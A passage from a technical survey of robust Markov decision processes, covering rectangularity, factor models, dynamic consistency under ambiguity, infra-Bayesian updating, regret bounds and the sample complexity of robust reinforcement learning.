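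### Why dynamic programming needs rectangularity

Dynamic programming finds values by solving a Bellman equation. The robust version minimizes separately in each state even when the states are linked, so it can combine p = 1 in A with p = 0 in B. In effect, it solves the problem for the s-rectangular extension, which is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the real uncertainty set.

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that dynamic programming gives the right answer on a convex, compact uncertainty set for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the set is s-rectangular.

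Suppose the extension contains a kernel Q that the real set 𝒫 does not. Because 𝒫 is convex and closed, some weighted sum of the transition probabilities is lower at Q than anywhere in 𝒫. If those weights are the rewards, γ is 0, and the agent picks its starting state and action uniformly at random, then its expected return is that weighted sum, up to a constant factor. Dynamic programming gives a worst case at least as low as the return under Q, which is lower than the return under any kernel in 𝒫.

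Grand-Clément proves a similar result about policies for convex, compact uncertainty sets in problems with at least two states and two actions. Such a set must be s-rectangular if, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, one policy is best from every starting state. Every linked set of this kind therefore produces the conflict between A and B for some choice of rewards and discount factor.

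Rectangularity is the weakest workable condition only in this sense. Dynamic programming may still work with a linked set for the rewards in a particular problem. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that where it fails, approximations or methods built for a specific kind of set may work.

### Factor models

One way to link states is to build all their transition probabilities from a few shared ingredients. In an r-rectangular set, each kernel has the form

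P(s, a, s′) = Σ uₛₐ(i) wᵢ(s′)

where the sum runs over r factors. Each factor wᵢ is an unknown probability distribution over next states, which Nature picks from its own set 𝒲ᵢ. The weights uₛₐ(i) are known. For example, one factor could describe what happens to patients who respond to a drug and another what happens to those who do not, with the chance of responding known for each stage of the disease.

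Goh and colleagues introduced these sets and showed how to evaluate policies efficiently. *Robust Markov Decision Process: Beyond Rectangularity* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) showed how to find optimal policies. Both results require the reward to depend only on the current state and action. In November 2026, Grand-Clément showed that without this condition, evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard even with a single factor, using a proof found by OpenAI's ChatGPT.

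The proof starts from an undirected graph and makes each vertex a state. With a single factor w, every state leads to the same distribution over next states. A move between two vertices earns 0 if an edge joins them and 1 otherwise, and staying at the same vertex also earns 1. The agent begins in a separate state where it earns nothing. After that, each pair of successive states is two independent draws from w, so Nature minimizes the return by making two draws land on joined vertices as often as possible. A theorem by Motzkin and Straus implies that its best choice is to spread w evenly over a largest clique (a clique is a group of vertices that are all joined to each other). If that clique has ω vertices, the agent earns 1 only when the same vertex comes up twice in a row, which has probability 1/ω. At γ = ½ the worst-case return is also 1/ω, so computing it would give the size of the largest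 clique, which is NP-hard to find.

The condition on rewards removes this difficulty because it gives Nature the same aim in every state. If the reward is r(s, a), Nature's one-step problem is to minimize

r(s, a) + γ Σ uₛₐ(i) [Σ wᵢ(s′) v(s′)]

The outer sum runs over factors and the inner one over next states. Nature should minimize each inner sum, and the factor that does this depends only on v, so the same factors are worst for every state and action. Nature would gain nothing from choosing different factors for different state-action pairs, so each stationary policy has the same worst-case return as it would under the sa-rectangular extension. This can fail if the reward also depends on the next state. If one state gives a reward for moving to X and another for moving to Y, a factor that is bad for the agent in the first state may be good for it in the second.

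So in the case that is easy to solve, the link does not make the agent any less cautious. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2025) extends this conclusion to every uncertainty set that dynamic programming handles correctly, provided that rewards do not depend on the next state. Policy evaluation then gives the same result for the set as for its s-rectangular extension, so the paper calls non-rectangularity "useless" in these cases. A factor model may still describe the evidence more naturally, but it will not give a better guarantee there.

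### Limiting how often Nature can deviate

Mannor, Mebel and Xu took a different approach in a 2012 paper called *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. They let Nature depart from the nominal kernel P̂ only a limited number of times. The agent keeps count, so the number of deviations left becomes part of the state. Let vⱼ(s) be the worst-case value of state s when Nature has j deviations left. With none left, v₀ is the ordinary value function for P̂. For j ≥ 1,

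vⱼ(s) = max over a of min{N, D}

N = Σ P̂(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ vⱼ(s′)]

D = min over p in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ vⱼ₋₁(s′)]

N is the value if Nature follows the nominal kernel, and D is the value if it uses up a deviation. If Nature is allowed k deviations at the start, the enlarged problem has k + 1 copies of the original states and can be solved by dynamic programming.

Suppose a safe action always earns 0.5, and a risky one earns 1 under the nominal kernel but 0 when Nature deviates. If Nature can deviate without limit, the agent always plays safe and earns a discounted total of 5 at γ = 0.9. If Nature can deviate only once, the agent can take the risk every time and be sure of at least 9, because the worst Nature can do is cancel the first reward. Each further deviation multiplies this guarantee by 0.9, so the risky action is still better with six deviations, when it guarantees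 5.31, but the agent plays safe with seven, when the guarantee falls to 4.78.

In this example the agent can see each deviation, because the reward disappears. Usually it sees only the next state, which may be possible under both the nominal kernel and the one Nature chose. Grand-Clément stresses that the method assumes the agent can observe Nature's choices, an assumption ordinary robust MDPs do not make.

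Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalized the idea in 2016 to k-rectangular sets, for finite-horizon problems in which the agent visits each state at most once. In a k-rectangular set, whatever past choices by Nature the agent has observed, the kernels still possible for the remaining states form one of at most k sets. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because Nature's past choices don't restrict its later ones. If Nature can deviate at most K times, there are at most K + 1 sets. The agent adds the current set to its state and plans as before.

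If friction has three possible levels, there are at most four such sets: one with all three levels possible, and one for each level once the agent has observed it. If friction can take any value in an interval, there are infinitely many, and the uncertainty set is not k-rectangular for any k. Even a union of l s-rectangular sets may need a k as large as 2ˡ, or about a million for l = 20.

### One error budget for the whole model

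A designer can also limit the total error in the model. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies sets in which the Lp distance between the whole kernel and the nominal one is at most β. At p = 2, the squared errors in all the transition probabilities sum to at most β². The larger the error in one state, the smaller the total error allowed in the others.

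A rectangular set that contains this one lets Nature make every error as large as possible at once. Kumar and colleagues compare the two sets to a ball and the cube around it. In ten dimensions, the ball fills about 0.25% of the cube. The rectangular set can therefore be much larger, but the difference in volume does not measure how much it lowers the worst-case return, because that return depends on a single kernel.

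Their method first fixes how Nature divides the budget, giving an amount b(s, a) to each state-action pair. The remaining problem is sa-rectangular, and its worst kernel has a simple form:

P(s, a, s′) = P̂(s, a, s′) − b(s, a) k(s′)

The vector k says which next states lose probability and which gain it, and it is the same for every state and action. Kumar and colleagues then write the loss from model error entirely in terms of the nominal model:

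loss = max over b and k of γ J_b (k · v) / (1 + γ k · v_b)

Here v is the policy's nominal value function, and J_b and v_b are the return and value function the policy would have if the rewards were b(s, a). Nature does the most damage by using its budget in states the policy visits often and by moving probability away from valuable states. The denominator accounts for how the changed transitions affect which states the policy visits later.

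To compute the loss for a fixed policy, the algorithm guesses a number, checks whether the true loss is larger, and repeats, halving the range each time. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes a number of checks proportional to log(1/ε). But each check requires maximizing the length of a matrix times b over all nonnegative b within the budget. For arbitrary matrices this is NP-hard at p = 2, so an exact polynomial-time method would have to exploit the special form of these matrices. Kumar and colleagues approximate the maximum with an eigenvector method. With S states and A actions, the stated total running time at p = 2 is proportional to S³A³ log(1/ε).

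The polynomial-time eigenvector method therefore gives only an approximate evaluation of one fixed policy. It can miss the worst division of the budget, making the policy look safer than it is. In tests with eight actions and equal computing time, it found much larger losses than random sampling. A standard local optimizer found slightly larger losses than the eigenvector method on average, though it sometimes got stuck at poor solutions. Because the optimizer and the eigenvector method both search for the largest loss, the eigenvector method must have missed the true worst case in some tests.

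Kumar and colleagues also argue that the known NP-hardness proof does not apply to their sets, because the proof needs many separate constraints and an Lp set has only one budget. This removes one reason to think exact evaluation is hard, but does not prove that it is easy. They assume that β is small enough for every kernel in the set to have valid probabilities. As stated, this assumption excludes nominal models with impossible transitions, because lowering a probability of zero would make it negative.

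Finding the best policy is harder still. Kumar and colleagues derive a formula for the best worst-case return, but it involves maximizing over a set that appears not to be convex, and they leave open how to use it. They also propose improving the policy by gradient steps, with a bound on the number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁸. That bound holds only if the evaluations become increasingly accurate, which the eigenvector method does not guarantee. It also applies only to stationary policies, but a policy that learns from its history can do better when uncertainty is linked.

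## Whether a worst-case planner learns and keeps to its plan

Learning from history can improve a policy only if past transitions carry information about later ones, as they do when Nature fixes one kernel for the whole process. If Nature may choose a new kernel at every step, past transitions may be useless for predicting later ones, and an agent that relies on them can do worse than one that ignores them. New information can also make a worst-case planner want to abandon its earlier plan.

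### A hidden fact that one step reveals

In Grand-Clément's three-state example, suppose that p, the first action's chance of reaching the good state, is either 0 or 1 and never changes. One action then always reaches the good state and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which.

The best stationary policy still flips a fair coin on every visit, which guarantees an expected return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. The agent can do much better by flipping the coin only on its first visit. If the chosen action leads to the good state, the agent repeats it forever, and otherwise it switches permanently to the other action. It then reaches the good state on every visit after the first, so its expected return is 4.29 for both values of p. No policy can guarantee more, because the first choice is always a guess. A Bayes-adaptive agent that gave the two values equal probability could follow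 the same policy.

This advantage disappears if p can be anything from 0 to 1. Nature can then set p to ½, which makes both actions equally good and leaves nothing to learn, so no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. This agrees with the theorem that every convex, compact s-rectangular set has an optimal stationary policy. The set containing only p = 0 and p = 1 is s-rectangular but not convex, so the theorem does not cover it.

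Still, the learning policy never does worse here than flipping a coin on every visit. After one transition it settles on the first action with probability p, so on later visits it reaches the good state with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below ½. If the true p is 0.9, its expected return is 3.60, compared with 2.37 for the coin-flipping policy. The two policies have the same worst case, so comparing only worst cases gives no reason to prefer the one that learns. Robust value iteration would return the coin-flipping policy.

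### A kernel that changes at every step

If Nature can instead choose between the two values 0 and 1 again on each visit, knowing the agent's policy and everything that has happened, the learning policy does badly. The agent's action is predictable after the first visit, so Nature can always pick the value that makes it fail, and the expected return drops to 0.45. The agent's best policy is to flip a coin on every visit, which gives 2.37. If Nature can also see the agent's action before choosing, no policy can guarantee a return above 0. The guarantee for the same two values is therefore 4.29, 2.37 or 0, depending only on when Nature chooses and what it has seen.

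Grand-Clément shows that this holds more generally. If Nature chooses after seeing the current state and action, the agent faces the same problem as in an ordinary robust MDP with the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains the original one. If Nature sees the state but not the action, the best stationary policy is the one for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original. In both cases, some stationary policy is optimal even among policies that use the whole history. So if a designer links the uncertainty in different states but lets Nature move in either of these ways, the link no longer constrains Nature.

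The link still holds if Nature must pick the whole kernel before it sees the current state, although a changing kernel can still lower the return more than a fixed one. Grand-Clément's example has two states, X and Y, and an agent with no choices. The agent starts in X and earns 1 in every period in which the state stays the same. One kernel sends it to X from both states, another sends it to Y from both, and Nature may use either kernel or any weighted average of them. At γ = 0.9, the expected return is at least 4.99 if Nature must keep to one kernel, but Nature can reduce it to 0 if it may alternate between the two so that the state changes in every period.

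Here Nature can't see the state and must plan from a belief about where the agent is, which the agent may exploit. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, Nature doesn't know where the agent starts but can work out the agent's location from then on. An agent that acts differently in the first period than in later ones guarantees an expected return of 5/16, compared with 3/10 for the best stationary policy.

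The right Nature to plan against depends on the application. Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a fixed kernel when the real environment is an MDP with the same states as the simulator. If the environment also depends on variables the agent never sees, the environment's behavior will seem to depend on the past, and a Nature that reacts to history is the better model. They also warn against giving Nature too much information. In a warehouse, a Nature that sees each stock order before setting demand could make demand low after every large order and high after every small one, which real customers are unlikely to do.

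### When dynamic programming gives the right answer

Most robust learning algorithms solve some form of the robust Bellman equation, so it matters whether the solution is the best guarantee the agent can get. Wang and colleagues examined this question under 36 combinations of assumptions. The agent and Nature may each use the full history, only the current state and the time, or only the current state. If Nature can use only the current state, its kernel stays fixed over time. The other assumptions concern the shape of the uncertainty set and whether the agent may randomize.

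| Uncertainty set | Can the agent randomize? | Where dynamic programming can fail |
|---|---|---|
| sa-rectangular | Yes or no | Nowhere |
| s-rectangular, convex | Yes | Nowhere |
| s-rectangular, not convex | Yes | Nature's kernel is fixed and the agent uses the time or its history |
| s-rectangular, convex or not | No | As in the row above, and also when Nature uses the time and the agent uses its history |

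Dynamic programming never fails on a rectangular set if Nature has at least as much information as the agent. Wang and colleagues say the failures occur because the agent can learn about Nature over a series of well-chosen actions, as it does when p is 0 or 1.

An agent can also gain from extra information without learning anything. Suppose p is fixed somewhere between 0 and 1 and the agent may not randomize. If it must always take the same action at the start, its guaranteed expected return is 0. An agent that can keep track of time can alternate between the two actions, which guarantees an expected return of at least 2.12 at γ = 0.9. The robust Bellman equation without randomization gives a value of 0, so it does not account for this plan.

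Wang and colleagues construct a policy for a fixed kernel from a non-convex set. The policy explores, estimates the kernel and adapts to it. Its guarantee approaches the best possible as γ approaches 1, because over a long horizon the agent loses little reward by exploring compared with what it gains from knowing the kernel.

### Why news can reverse a worst-case preference

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. An agent can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow", and a winning bet pays 1. The chance of black or yellow is 2/3 whatever the ratio. The chance of red or yellow could be as low as 1/3, if there are no yellow balls. A worst-case agent therefore prefers to bet on black or yellow.

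Now someone draws a ball and tells the agent that it is not yellow. Suppose the agent updates each prior in its set separately by Bayes' rule. If the urn has no black balls, the ball is certainly red. If it has 60 black balls, the ball is red with probability 1/3. The worst-case chance of winning is now 0 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so the agent wants to switch to "red or yellow". Had the ball been yellow, both bets would have won. So the agent prefers "black or yellow" before the draw, even though it knows that it will like "red or yellow" at least as much whatever it is told.

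Economists say that such preferences violate dynamic consistency. An agent that follows them can end up with a worse bet than the one it started with. If it starts with "black or yellow" and switches when it hears "not yellow", it ends up with a bet that wins on red or yellow, and its worst-case chance of winning falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

Linked uncertainty produces the same conflict in a robust MDP. In the earlier example of states A and B, whose rewards depended on the same unknown p, the best plan before the coin toss was to take the risk in B half the time. Once the agent is in B, the worst case there makes it prefer to play safe. If it does, its guarantee before the toss falls from ¼ to 0.

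### Consistency through a larger set

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, asked which worst-case agents avoid such reversals. They assumed that the agent satisfies a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every moment and that only outcomes that are still possible affect its preferences. Under these and a few milder assumptions, they proved that the agent is dynamically consistent exactly when its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule.

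Rectangular here means that the set contains every prior made by combining one prior's probabilities for the next piece of news with other priors' updated beliefs after that news. The urn's original set is not rectangular. Under the prior with no yellow balls, the ball is certain not to be yellow. Under the prior with no black balls, a ball that isn't yellow is certain to be red. A rectangular set must also contain the prior that combines these two certainties, under which the ball is certain to be red, although everyone knows that only a third of the balls are red.

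Adding all such combinations gives the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one. In this set the worst case for "black or yellow" is 0 and the worst case for "red or yellow" is still 1/3. The agent now prefers "red or yellow" from the start and doesn't change its mind. It has become consistent by losing the preference that made it an example of ambiguity aversion. The same happens with the less extreme set that Epstein and Schneider use, in which the chance of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Enlarging that set lowers the worst case for "black or yellow" from 2/3 to 4/9, while the worst case for "red or yellow" stays at 1/2.

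Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent receives information. If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, because the chance of red is known. A designer who uses the enlarged set therefore has to know what the agent will observe and when.

Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic in the urn, but they argue that it is natural in many other settings. Their first example is a quantity that rises or falls by one each period, where the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies in some interval. If that chance may differ from one period to the next, the set is already rectangular and needs no enlargement. This is the same assumption as a Nature that chooses afresh at each step, and it is just as pessimistic about learning. They also separate the set of models an agent thinks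 possible from the set it uses to choose. On this reading, the prior that makes red certain is only a device for planning backwards from the end, and the agent need not believe it, although it still determines which bet the agent takes.

Later work found similar restrictions on other kinds of ambiguity aversion. *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022) derives a condition resembling rectangularity for agents that weight their priors smoothly instead of taking the minimum over them. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (Marinacci, Principi and Stanca, 2023) shows that, under a standard assumption about preferences over time, recursive planning forces an agent's ambiguity aversion to be constant, meaning that adding the same sure amount of utility to every outcome does not change it.

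### Infra-Bayesianism and the branches that did not happen

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, keeps the original set and changes how the agent updates it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described it as a mathematical framework for handling non-realizability in reinforcement learning. A problem is non-realizable if none of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true. The usual guarantees for Bayesian agents assume that one of them is true, which is implausible for an agent much smaller than the world it has to predict.

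An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments instead of a single one. It can describe some regularities exactly and leave everything else open. For example, a household robot may have good probabilities for how its arm moves, but only a wide range of possibilities for what people will do. The hypothesis is true if the real environment is in the set, and the agent values each policy by its worst case over the set.

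Prior-by-prior updating applies Bayes' rule to each prior separately, which rescales its remaining probabilities and discards how likely the observation was under that prior. The infra-Bayesian rule keeps this information. It first leaves the remaining probabilities unscaled and adds the expected payoff, under that prior, from the branches that did not happen. It then rescales all the results together, which doesn't change their order.

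In the urn, let x be the chance of black, so that the chance of yellow is 2/3 − x. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the bet on "black or yellow" scores x for black plus 2/3 − x for the yellow branch, which adds up to 2/3 for every x. The bet on "red or yellow" scores 1/3 + (2/3 − x), which is 1/3 in the worst case, when x = 2/3. Both scores are the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps its bet.

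This doesn't contradict Epstein and Schneider's theorem, because it breaks their assumption that preferences depend only on outcomes that are still possible. An infra-Bayesian agent that knows the ball isn't yellow still takes into account what it would have won if the ball had been yellow. A worst-case agent that ignores such outcomes must either enlarge its set or be ready to abandon good plans, though some will consider it irrational to count them. In effect, the infra-Bayesian agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) connects the framework to updateless decision theory, which recommends choosing this way.

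### Learning which set is true

A worst-case agent with a single fixed set may never try an action that it can't yet trust, like the agent in the first section that always took the safe payment of 0.5. An agent with many sets can learn which of them are true. Suppose its hypotheses are that, whatever has happened so far, the risky action pays on average at least 0.4, at least 0.5, at least 0.6, and so on. If the action really succeeds 80% of the time, every bound up to 0.8 is true. To do nearly as well as the strongest true bound guarantees, the agent has to try the risky action.

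*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) turned this into a general theory. In each of T rounds, the agent picks an action and makes an observation, which determines its reward. A model assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions over observations. Nature may pick any distribution in that set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Let V be the highest worst-case expected reward per round of any action under the model. The agent's regret against a true model is VT minus its expected total reward. This is a lower standard than the usual comparison with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it because, in some robust MDPs, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

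Their algorithm forms its forecasts with a simulated betting market. Each model has a bettor that bets against the current forecast when it lies outside the model's set. The algorithm sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the forecasts kept straying from a true model's set, that model's bettor would eventually own more money than the market contains, which is impossible. A forecast's error is a distance between probability distributions that ranges from 0 to 1. With 1,000 models, the summed squared error relative to any true model stays below about 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds the agent plays.

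Forecasts can be accurate in this sense and still be too high. If a true model implies that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the forecasts exceed the agent's actual reward. This limits the total overestimate to an amount proportional to the square root of T. The agent then chooses actions that either have low regret or help distinguish the remaining models.

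For robust MDPs split into separate episodes, the resulting regret is at most proportional to H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew as T to the power 2/3. Cutting the average regret per episode to a tenth takes about 100 times as many episodes under the new bound and 1,000 times as many under the old one. But the new bound grows faster with the number of states. On the same reward scale and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is lower than the old one only after more than S⁷A episodes, which is 20 million for ten states and two actions.

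The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, so nobody could run it on a large problem. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret proportional to √T here. One exists for the closely related problem of learning a two-player game, but it requires the agent to see its opponent's moves, and an agent in the real world doesn't see which distribution Nature picked. There is also a gap between their general upper and lower bounds: in one case, regret is known only to grow at least as fast as √T and at most as fast as T to the power ¾. The bounds are still good enough to show which problems an agent can learn at all.

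*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements the theory in a working agent. In an environment with Knightian uncertainty, where the agent cannot assign probabilities, the infra-Bayesian agent had lower worst-case regret than classical reinforcement learning. Since the agent is designed for the worst case, we can infer little from this result about how much reward it gives up in ordinary conditions.

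The theory also requires a true hypothesis, though it makes one much easier to find. Some set on the agent's list has to contain the real environment, and that set has to be informative. A hypothesis that allows anything is always true, but its worst-case value is so low that every policy has zero regret against it. Finally, the bound for robust MDPs assumes that each episode starts afresh, so an agent that makes a mistake while exploring can recover in the next episode. An agent that can break something permanently needs other protection, such as a mentor to ask before it acts.

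## How much data a robust policy needs

To plan against a worst case, an agent needs a nominal kernel at the centre of the uncertainty set, and it usually has to estimate that kernel from samples. How many samples does it need to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible? In most research on this question, the uncertainty set is a ball of fixed radius ρ around the true nominal kernel and represents changes after training.

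The standard setting gives the agent a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the agent chooses. With S states, A actions and N samples of each state-action pair, the total is NSA samples. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and uncertainty sets are sa-rectangular unless stated otherwise. The rates below leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Ordinary planning, with no uncertainty set, needs SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, and no method can do better. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this requirement by 1,000.

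### Planning with an estimated ball

The plug-in method estimates each transition probability by its frequency in the samples, draws a ball of radius ρ around the estimate, and runs robust value iteration. For fixed state values, an ordinary estimate of the expected next value is unbiased, but the plug-in estimate of the worst-case expectation is too high on average, or at best unbiased. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the worst-case expectation over a total variation, chi-squared or KL ball is a convex function of the ball's centre.

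Suppose a disaster has a true probability of 0.001. Within a KL ball of radius 0.1 around the true distribution, its worst-case probability is about 0.037. But an agent with 100 samples has a 90% chance of never seeing the disaster. The agent then estimates its probability as zero, and every distribution in a KL ball around that estimate also gives it zero probability, so the agent plans as if the disaster were impossible.

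Robust planning also changes how errors spread from state to state. In ordinary planning, they accumulate along the paths the policy takes in one fixed model. In robust planning, the paths depend on Nature's reply, which in turn depends on uncertain values. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi and colleagues, 2023) therefore bounds overestimates and underestimates separately, using a different worst-case kernel for each.

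### Cheaper for one ball, dearer for another

Shi and colleagues found that robustness can make learning cheaper or more expensive, depending on the ball. Total variation (TV) distance is half the L1 distance. For a TV ball of radius ρ, the plug-in method needs

SA/((1 − γ)² max{1 − γ, ρ} ε²)

samples, and a lower bound matches this. Once ρ exceeds 1 − γ, robust learning needs fewer samples than ordinary learning. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, it needs a tenth as many.

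A TV ball can reduce the number of samples needed because it narrows the gap B between the highest and lowest state values. Each state-action pair needs a number of samples roughly proportional to B/((1 − γ)²ε²). In an ordinary MDP, B can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), which gives the ordinary rate. In a TV ball, Nature can mix any next-state distribution with a probability ρ of landing in the worst state. Even the best state then carries that risk at every step, so B is at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − ρ)). At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, this bound is 9.2, compared with 100 for an ordinary MDP.

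The agent needs less data partly because its goal is less demanding. At ρ = 1 the ball contains every transition kernel, so the agent needs no data about transitions, but its guarantee is as weak as possible.

A chi-squared ball can have the opposite effect because it magnifies errors in small probabilities. If a bad outcome has probability p, Nature can raise it to p + √(ρp(1 − p)). With ρ = 0.25, a probability of 1% becomes 6.0%. If the agent underestimates the probability as 0.5%, it calculates a worst case of only 4.0%, so an error of half a percentage point grows to about two points. In a TV ball, Nature adds ρ to both probabilities, so the error stays the same.

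More generally, the sampling error in a small p is about √(p/N), which shrinks as p does. When p is much smaller than ρ, a chi-squared ball turns this into an error of about ½√(ρ/N), which stays the same as p shrinks. This matters most over long horizons, where even a tiny chance of disaster at each step has a large effect on the return.

KL balls have the same weakness, and until recently the bounds for them were loose. The best earlier upper bound was SA/(p(1 − γ)⁴ε²), where p is now the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal kernel. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) improved this bound and proved new lower bounds in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*. The table gives current bounds as multiples of the ordinary rate, for radii between 1 − γ and 1. The chi-squared bounds are the ones Wang, Bastian and colleagues attribute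 to Shi and colleagues. The last column uses γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.1 and p = 0.05.

| Ball | Upper bound | Lower bound | Example (upper, lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | (1 − γ)/ρ | (1 − γ)/ρ | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | 1 + √ρ/(1 − γ) | 1 + ρ/(1 − γ) | 33, 11 |
| KL | 1 + min{exp(ρ/p), √ρ/p} + √ρ/(1 − γ) | max{1, ρ exp(ρ)/(1 − γ), ρ²(1 − γ)/p} | 39, 11 |

The older KL bound gives a multiple of 2,000 in this example. The amount of uncertainty differs between rows, because a radius of 0.1 allows different changes in each ball.

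When the KL radius ρ is below both (1 − γ)² and p, the new upper bound equals the ordinary rate, so a little robustness requires almost no extra data. The upper and lower bounds are furthest apart when some transitions are very rare. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 0.01 and p = 0.00001, the upper bound is about 10,000 times the lower one, and the amount of data actually needed could be anywhere between them.

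At the other extreme, once the radius ρ reaches log(1/p), or about 4.6 for p = 0.01, Nature can put all the probability on the worst next state that is possible under the nominal kernel. The agent then needs to know only which transitions can happen, not how likely they are. This requires SA/p samples, with a matching lower bound, and the number no longer depends on ε.

### Learning without storing a model

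The plug-in method stores up to S²A transition probabilities, which is a billion for 10,000 states and ten actions. Q-learning stores one value for each state-action pair, or 100,000 here. After each transition, it moves the value of the latest pair a small step towards the reward plus the discounted value of the observed next state.

A robust version of Q-learning cannot simply use the observed next state, because that state comes from the nominal kernel and not the worst one. For a TV ball, the algorithm in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025) imitates the worst kernel's shift of probability by replacing sampled states whose value is above a threshold with a fixed state. It learns from one continuous run of experience under a fixed policy, with no generative model.

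In their October 2026 revision, the number of steps needed to estimate every action's robust value within ε is

1/(μ(1 − γ)³ max{1 − γ, ρ} ε²) + t/(μ(1 − γ))

Here μ is the long-run share of time spent on the least-visited state-action pair, and t is the time the run takes to settle into its long-run pattern. There are SA such shares and they sum to one, so 1/μ is at least SA. The guarantee therefore depends on a data-collecting policy that keeps trying every action in every state. Even with a generative model, the algorithm's rate is 1/(1 − γ) times the best possible, a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. Ordinary Q-learning provably has the same extra factor. Jiao and Li expect that robust Q-learning cannot avoid it either, but they do not prove this.

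With a KL ball, the difficulty is that the worst case depends on the spread of next-state values, which a single sample does not reveal. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, use an approximation for small radii:

worst-case expectation ≈ mean − √(2ρ) × standard deviation

In the earlier example with next-state values of 10, 4 and 0, this approximation gives 4.39 at ρ = 0.1, close to the exact 4.37. The algorithm keeps running averages of the next state's value and its square, calculates the standard deviation from them, and updates the action values more slowly. It converges to the solution of the approximate equation, with an error proportional to 1/√n after n rounds of one sample per state-action pair. That solution differs from the true robust values by an amount proportional to ρ. The proof requires γ(1 + √(2ρ)) to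 be below 1, so at γ = 0.9 the radius ρ must be under about 0.006, but Wang and Zhang report that the method often works with much larger radii.

### Long-run average reward

All the discounted rates that depend on ε grow without limit as γ approaches 1. For tasks that continue indefinitely, researchers instead study the average reward per step. The horizon is then replaced by the bias span, which is the extra total reward an agent collects by starting in the best state rather than the worst, before the effect of the starting state fades.

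Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, settled the rate for TV balls up to logarithmic factors. They assume that under every policy and every kernel in the set, the agent ends up in the same group of recurring states wherever it starts. Let H₀ be the bias span in the nominal problem and H_ρ the span in the robust one. The best robust average reward is at most ρH₀ below the best nominal one. If ε is larger than about ρH₀, an ordinary policy is already good enough, and the agent needs SA min{H₀, H_ρ}/ε² samples. For smaller ε, the requirement rises to

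SA(min{H₀, H_ρ} + ρH_ρ²)/ε²

A lower bound matches both rates. The extra term ρH_ρ² reflects the additional data needed for robustness. If every state-action pair has the same radius, the compression argument for TV balls gives H_ρ ≤ 1/ρ, so the extra term is at most H_ρ. It can be much larger if the radius is smaller in some states than in others, which Yang and colleagues allow.

Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, make weaker assumptions and cover more kinds of set, including KL and Wasserstein balls and s-rectangular versions. For KL balls, they assume only that some policy connects any two states, apart from states that the agent eventually leaves for good, and that the radius is too small for Nature to remove any possible transition. For TV and Wasserstein balls, any positive radius will do. The rate is SA H_ρ²/(p²ε²), where p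 is again the smallest positive transition probability. They do not prove a matching lower bound, so the squared terms may come from the method of proof rather than the problem itself.

### When training never reaches the states that matter

A generative model lets the agent sample transitions from any state. Most agents instead learn by acting in a training environment, where they see only the states they reach. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proved that robust learning can be impossible in this setting, however long training lasts.

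Their example has a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, which gives 0. Each episode has three steps and starts in the good state. In training, the agent never leaves the good state. After training, the transition kernel can be any in a TV ball of radius ρ, so the agent may move to the bad state with probability ρ. In the bad state, one action returns the agent to the good state with nominal probability 0.9 and the other with nominal probability 0.1, but the training data doesn't show which is which.

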